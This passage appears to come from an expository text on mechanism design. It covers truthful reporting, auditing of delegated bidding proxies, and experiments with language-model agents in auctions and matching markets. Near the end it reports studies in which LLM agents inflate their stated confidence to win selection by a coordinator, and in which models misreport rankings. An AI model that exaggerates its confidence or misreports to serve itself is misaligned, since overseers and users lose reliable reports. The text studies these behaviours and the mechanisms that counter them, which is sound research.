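Some useful rules have no such version. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that stable matching mechanisms, including the doctors' algorithm, generally can't meet Li's standard. Designers can instead try to explain the existing rule better. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) tested several explanations of this kind of algorithm. Many participants learned to calculate its results without understanding why honesty was best. They understood this better when told that the others' reports determine which places they can get, and that they then receive whichever of those places they ranked highest. On average, however, this description changed what people reported only a little.

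Telling people more about their incentives can even make them less honest. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied the binarized scoring rule, which rewards people for stating how likely they think an event is. Someone who states a probability *q* wins a prize with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. Stating their true belief always gives them the best chance of winning. When the experimenters gave participants an objective probability and clear information about these incentives, more than 40 percent of the reports were wrong, and only 15 percent of participants consistently reported the truth.

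The incentives are again weak near the truth. If the event has a 30 percent chance, stating 30 percent wins the prize 79 percent of the time, and stating 50 percent wins it 75 percent. People who study these numbers may see little reason to be exact, or may misread them as a reason to choose a safer answer in the middle. Simply telling people that honesty is in their interest may work better than showing them every payoff, but only if they have reason to trust whoever tells them.

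### From the laboratory to mediators in use

Casella and colleagues, following Chen and Ledyard, compare the laboratory to a wind tunnel for mechanisms. A mechanism that fails there probably needs a new design, but one that succeeds may still fail in the field. The peace experiment gave mediation favorable conditions. Everyone knew the prior and could see the plan, the computer always followed the plan, and participants had 20 rounds to practice. A real mediator can rarely count on all of this, so the plan's failure in the laboratory is a serious warning.

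The percentages from the peace experiment may not carry over to real disputes. Participants earned $28 on average, while governments have advisers and far more at stake. More careful calculation wouldn't necessarily bring more peace, because the students accepted most equal splits even though rejecting them would have paid slightly better. Contestants who calculated perfectly would have rejected them all. Professional mediators, however, have reputations to protect, so they may find it easier than the student mediators did to walk out when their plan requires it.

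Experience also affects honesty. In the direct-talk sessions of Blume and colleagues, senders reported state 2 honestly 39 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and 12 percent of the time in the last ten. People who use a mediator every day will probably behave like senders in the later rounds. But *Designing Simple Mechanisms* points out that some people enter a school-choice system or a high-stakes auction only once and can't learn from experience. The first rounds are a better guide to how those people will behave.

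People may also be more honest in everyday life than in a laboratory. When researchers phoned a representative sample of Germans at home and paid them according to a private result that nobody could check, the answers closely matched what honest reporting would produce. In similar laboratory tests, many students report whatever pays most. A designer who relies on student data may therefore guard against lies that the mediator's actual users would rarely tell, and end up with a less effective plan. Testing future users, as Rees-Jones and Skowronek did with medical students, reduces this risk, although those students still knew they were in an experiment.

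## Testing proxies and AI agents that report or act

Many bidders no longer choose their own bids. Advertisers, for example, tell a program what an ad slot is worth to them, and it bids for them in a series of auctions. A proxy is a program that receives a player's report and chooses that player's action. Even if the auction rewards honest bids, a player may gain by giving the proxy a false report. If the proxy is a language model, nobody can tell from its code how it chooses actions, so a designer has to test how it responds to reports.

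### What a client gains by lying to a proxy

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, answers the question for proxies that follow a fixed rule. Let πᵢ(*r*) be the action that player *i*'s proxy takes after the report *r*, and let *A*ᵢ be the set of all actions that some report would produce. Let *U*ᵢ(*a* | *t*ᵢ) be the expected payoff from action *a* to a client of true type *t*ᵢ, when the other clients are honest with their own proxies. The proxy's within-range regret is

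*W*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) = max over *a* in *A*ᵢ of *U*ᵢ(*a* | *t*ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(πᵢ(*t*ᵢ) | *t*ᵢ).

This is the gap between the best action that any report could have produced and the action that an honest report does produce. The most that the client can gain by lying is

*G*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) = max over *r* of *U*ᵢ(πᵢ(*r*) | *t*ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(πᵢ(*t*ᵢ) | *t*ᵢ).

The two formulas always give the same value. As *r* runs through every possible report, πᵢ(*r*) runs through exactly the actions in *A*ᵢ, so the two maxima are equal, and both formulas subtract the same honest payoff. Honesty is therefore best for the client exactly when an honest report leads the proxy to take the best action that any report could lead it to take.

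In the earlier first-price auction, where the rival bids half their value, the mediator who bids the reported value has a within-range regret of 0.32 for a bidder with a value of 0.8. The mediator who halves every report has zero within-range regret for that bidder.

A proxy can have low within-range regret and still play badly. A program that always bids 10 has no within-range regret, because the client's report never changes the bid, but 10 may be a very bad bid. To judge how well a proxy plays, a tester has to compare its action with every action the auction allows, including those that no report would produce. In 60,000 randomly generated games, Dube found an average regret of 1.64 by this wider comparison and 1.17 within range, and only the within-range figure measures the incentive to lie.

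### A cap that rewards exaggeration

Suppose a client values an object at 200 in a first-price auction, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. The client's best bid is 100, half the value, which wins a third of the time and earns 33.3 on average. But to prevent overspending, the platform caps the proxy's bids at 40 percent of the reported value. An honest report then leads to a bid of 80, which earns 32 on average. If the client instead reports a value of 250, which is 1.25 times the true value, the proxy bids 100 and the client earns 1.3 more on average.

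The platform's rule hasn't prevented any bid that the client wanted to make. It has only changed which report leads to it.

### Twenty-five language models under a cap

Dube tested this in July 2026 with 25 language models from five providers, each acting as a proxy in the auction just described. The client's value was 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300, and Dube instructed each model to maximize the client's expected surplus. A separate program then reduced the model's bid, leaving the first 40 unchanged and counting only 40 percent of anything above that. Dube added this reduction for the experiment and didn't tell the models about it.

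Each model received 25 different reports, from 50 to 650. Seventeen of the models bid half of the reported value every time, up to a maximum of 300, and so had identical results:

| Client's true value | Final bid after an honest report | Most profitable report | Final bid after that report | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 125 | 49 | 0.12 |
| 150 | 54 | 250 | 74 | 1.47 |
| 200 | 64 | 375 | 99 | 4.32 |
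| 250 | 74 | 500 | 124 | 8.67 |
| 300 | 84 | 600 | 144 | 14.40 |

For these models, within-range regret averages 5.79, and the most profitable report averages 1.76 times the true value. An honest client gives up about 15 percent of the profit that the best bids would earn. The other eight models have lower regret, between 2.24 and 5.77, but mostly because they bid less precisely, so their clients aren't necessarily better served.

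Any model that bids exactly half of each report arrives at the shared figure of 5.79, so the finding about the models is that so many of them bid this way. No clients took part, so the test measures how much a lie would earn but not whether real advertisers would find it.

A first-price auction might itself seem to give clients a reason to lie, so Dube repeated the test with one model from each provider in a second-price auction, where a bidder should bid the full value. All five models did so, and without the cap their clients would have had no reason to lie. With the cap, clients gained by lying at four of the five values, and the best report was on average 1.54 times the true value. Lying didn't help at a value of 300, because an honest report already led to the highest bid the proxy could make.

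### Where to put the cap

When one bid is uniquely best for a client, a cap on a fixed proxy may make it place a different bid if the client reports honestly. If another report would still lead to the best bid, the client gains by sending that report, so honesty is no longer optimal.

A platform can keep clients honest by ruling out the best bid. When Dube applied a strict limit of 40 to the bids already collected, no client of any of the 25 models could gain by lying. But clients lost an average of 16.2 out of a possible 37.5 because of the limit.

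The platform can also let the proxy choose from a list of permitted bids, instead of altering its bid afterwards. In a further test, five models could bid a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four of them chose half, which left their clients no reason to lie. GPT-4o usually chose three quarters, so its clients would have gained by understating their values by about a third. Telling the models the formula for the original cap worked less well. Two of them adjusted for it almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected and gave their clients more reason to lie than before.

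### Auditing a proxy by sampling

If the table of types and actions is short, an auditor can calculate within-range regret exactly. This is much harder with many players, because the payoff from a report depends on every combination of types the others might have. Forty other players with two possible types each have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Dube proves that the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The proof uses a mechanism in which a player who lies gets 1 if the others' types satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected gain from lying equals the share of combinations that satisfy it.

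An auditor can estimate the gain instead, as follows.

1. Draw the other players' types at random from the prior. If types are correlated, the draw must take the client's own type into account.
2. Run all the proxies and record what the client earns from an honest report and from each alternative.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results for each report.
4. Subtract the honest average from the highest one.

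The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so four times as many draws halve it. For example, if a client's payoff has a standard deviation of 50, the average of 10,000 draws will usually be within about 1 of the true average.

More draws don't help if the auditor never tries the most profitable lie. In the test of 25 models, the most profitable report for a client with a value of 200 was 380, but the nearest report on the list was 375. The difference was negligible because profit changes smoothly with the bid. A language model that accepts descriptions in ordinary words can receive far more reports than anyone could list, and searching only some of them will tend to underestimate the gain from lying. Dube therefore recommends using search methods that can't underestimate the gain, where these exist, or running many searches from different starting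 points, and in either case adding a margin for sampling error.

An audit also applies only to the version of the proxy that the auditor tested. If an update changes each of *n* proxies' actions by at most Δ, and a change of one unit in any action changes a payoff by at most *L*, the largest gain from lying can rise by at most 2*Ln*Δ. With two proxies and *L* equal to 1, an auditor who has allowed a margin of 1 for this rise must test again before the changes to either proxy's actions add up to more than 0.25. Many small updates may therefore need only one new audit, but if a provider changes a model without telling anyone, the auditor cannot know when that audit is due.

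### Proxies that learn from one another

Many bidding programs adjust their bids based on the results of earlier auctions. A typical one starts by trying all bids equally often, then shifts towards those that would have earned more. A client's report to such a program also affects what the other programs learn.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated two learning programs bidding in a long series of second-price auctions, with reported values of 1 and 0.5. The program with the higher value soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won nearly every time. The other program then earned nothing whatever it bid, so it never learned to bid its full value. Its bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5, so the winner paid only about 0.27 on average.

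A client whose true value is 0.4 can exploit this against a rival with a value of 0.5. If the client reports honestly, its program loses every time, but if the client claims a value of 1, the program always wins at an average price of 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. In a first-price auction, the winning program learns to pay about as much as the losing client's value, if the programs belong to a common class and their bids settle into a stable pattern. The clients then effectively face a second-price auction, so honesty is best. This reverses the result for a fixed proxy that always bids the reported value, where clients should lie in the first-price auction and be honest in the second-price one.

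The result depends on how the programs learn. Kolumbus and Nisan point to earlier research in which programs that first tried random bids for long enough did learn to bid their full values. Clients can lower the price further if they can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes how the client with the highest value can win by paying the others a tiny amount to bid zero, and proves that the ordinary second-price auction is unstable when such payments are possible.

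Outside auctions, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two firms whose programs choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each firm has a unit cost of 1/2. The table shows the outcomes when the firms tell their programs the truth and when they don't.

| Cost reported by firm 1 | Cost reported by firm 2 | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
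|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the truth) | 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 (the truth) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its program produces too much, and firm 2's program learns to produce less. Firm 1 gains more from firm 2's cut in output than it loses by overproducing. But firm 2 can do the same, and when both firms choose their reports strategically, in equilibrium they both report 2/5 and earn less than if both had been honest.

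An auditor who held the rival's output fixed would miss this incentive. If firm 2 kept producing 1/6, firm 1's program would respond to the same lie by producing 11/48, and firm 1's profit would fall from 0.028 to 0.024. Dube presents the identity as a general version of these results, but the identity takes the other proxies' actions as given. To apply it to learning programs, the auditor has to let all of them learn again after each report and compare the long-run payoffs.

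### Language models in matching markets

Some proxies know their client's preferences and must decide what to report to a mediator. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested such agents in markets with five applicants and five places. Each applicant's agent submitted a ranking and knew everyone's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier to find. The researchers tested two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five sets of preferences in three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran each combination 100 times under each of five rules.

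Under deferred acceptance, the algorithm that assigns American doctors to hospitals, honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants. An efficiency-adjusted version finds applicants who displaced someone from a place and later lost it themselves, removes their claims to those places, and runs the algorithm again. This can give applicants places they like better, but applicants can sometimes gain by lying. In a random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order from the remaining places, so nobody gains by lying.

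| Rule | Honest rankings by language models | Honest rankings by people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The figures for people come from earlier experiments. The preferences and instructions for the first two rules matched those in one of these experiments, so the comparison is fairly close. The models were more honest under the rule that never rewards lying, while people were more honest under the adjusted version, even though it can reward lying.

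The models lied most often under the Boston rule, which makes each acceptance final at once. An applicant who wastes a first choice on a popular place may find the second choice already full. Lying agents often got a place they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, lies often backfired, even when the preferences made a helpful lie possible. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or reasoned too elaborately about it.

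Incentives alone didn't determine how honest the agents were. Honesty is a dominant strategy under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities, yet in most of the tests Gemini submitted honest rankings only 70 to 90 percent of the time. Averaged over all five rules, agents were about four percentage points less honest in job markets than in school or nursery markets, though the rules were the same.

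Some agents named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They may have been recalling published descriptions of well-known rules. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will be as honest under an unfamiliar rule, even if honesty is a dominant strategy there too.

### Language models in auctions

Models also differ a good deal from one another. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two Llama models bid in the same auction, where honesty was a dominant strategy. One bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one. The object went to the right bidder every time, so a tester who looked only at outcomes would have seen no difference. An earlier run had made the first model look less honest than it was, because the software recorded a number from the model's reasoning as its bid.

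Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in sealed-bid second-price auctions with values from 0 to 49. All four bid below their values on average, by 0.5 to 5.3, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid above theirs. In an ascending auction, the average shortfall was 0.1 to 1.2. More capable models bid close to their true values even in the sealed auction.

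Instructions that briefly explained why honesty is safe cut the average ranking error in deferred acceptance from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. Advice to think through the algorithm's rounds or consider opponents' beliefs made the models' choices worse overall. In the auctions, the instructions that improved bids didn't bring a matching improvement in the models' explanations of their plans. Zhu and colleagues conclude that testers should judge agents by their choices, because a good explanation isn't evidence of a good bid.

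These agents' task ended when they submitted a bid or ranking. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) proves a revelation principle for AI agents that report and then act over several periods. The principle requires both honesty and obedience, but the paper does not test any agents.

### Agents that overstate their confidence

When several AI agents work on a task, a coordinator may use only the contributions from the agents that report the most confidence. An agent that benefits from being chosen then has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six language-model agents that offered material in answer to 200 web queries, with a coordinator choosing two agents for each query. They kept each agent's material and initial confidence fixed, then asked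 for its confidence again under different payoffs.

| Payoff | Average change in confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff for selection |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat) | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection and a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The neutral repeat matters because the agents' second answers differed from their first by 0.185 on average even when nothing was at stake. Exaggeration is the additional shift that appeared when being selected brought a benefit.

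The accuracy score was a Brier score, which falls with the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If this score is the agent's only reward, it does best by reporting honestly. But overstating its confidence by *d* lowers its score by only *d*² on average, so the agent gains by lying whenever being selected is worth more than *d*². If it needs to add only 0.05 to be chosen, the lie lowers its expected score by 0.0025.

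The coordinator can remove this temptation by charging each selected agent exactly what being selected is worth to it, so that only the accuracy score depends on the report. Zhou and colleagues add a credit for useful contributions and a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge for displacing others. With both in place, a lie that changes who is chosen lowers the agent's payoff by nearly twice as much on average, which matters if the agent can calculate its payoffs only roughly.

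In a second experiment, the agents could look up the expected payoff from each possible report before choosing which to make. With the accuracy score alone, 75.3 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. The simple charge reduced this to 2.1 percent and the fuller mechanism to 0.8 percent. But the selection exactly matched the one honest reports would have produced in 92.5 percent of cases under the simple charge, compared with 85.5 percent under the fuller mechanism. Agents may do worse when they have to work out the payoffs themselves.

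Both methods require the coordinator to know how much selection is worth to an agent. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 5 percent error in this value, the fuller mechanism made exactly the right selection 46.5 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for the simple charge.

The coordinator also has to find out whether contributions were useful, which can be expensive. It can instead check a random sample and scale up the payments. If it checks one contribution in ten, a contribution that scores 0.8 earns 8 if checked and nothing otherwise, so the average payment is unchanged. But in the two tasks the researchers simulated, checking a tenth of contributions made the variance of payments 15 and 30 times as large as checking all of them. An agent that cares only about its average payoff would still be honest, but one that dislikes risk might not be.

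Asking agents about their incentives can change what they do, so agents that a tester questions before they report may behave differently from agents that nobody questions. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies agents that report their confidence to a user who is deciding whether to delegate a task. Under one procedure, the agents acted on their stated values 95.2 percent of the time. Under another, which asked them to predict how the user would respond, most of their lost payoff came from failing to act on their own predictions.
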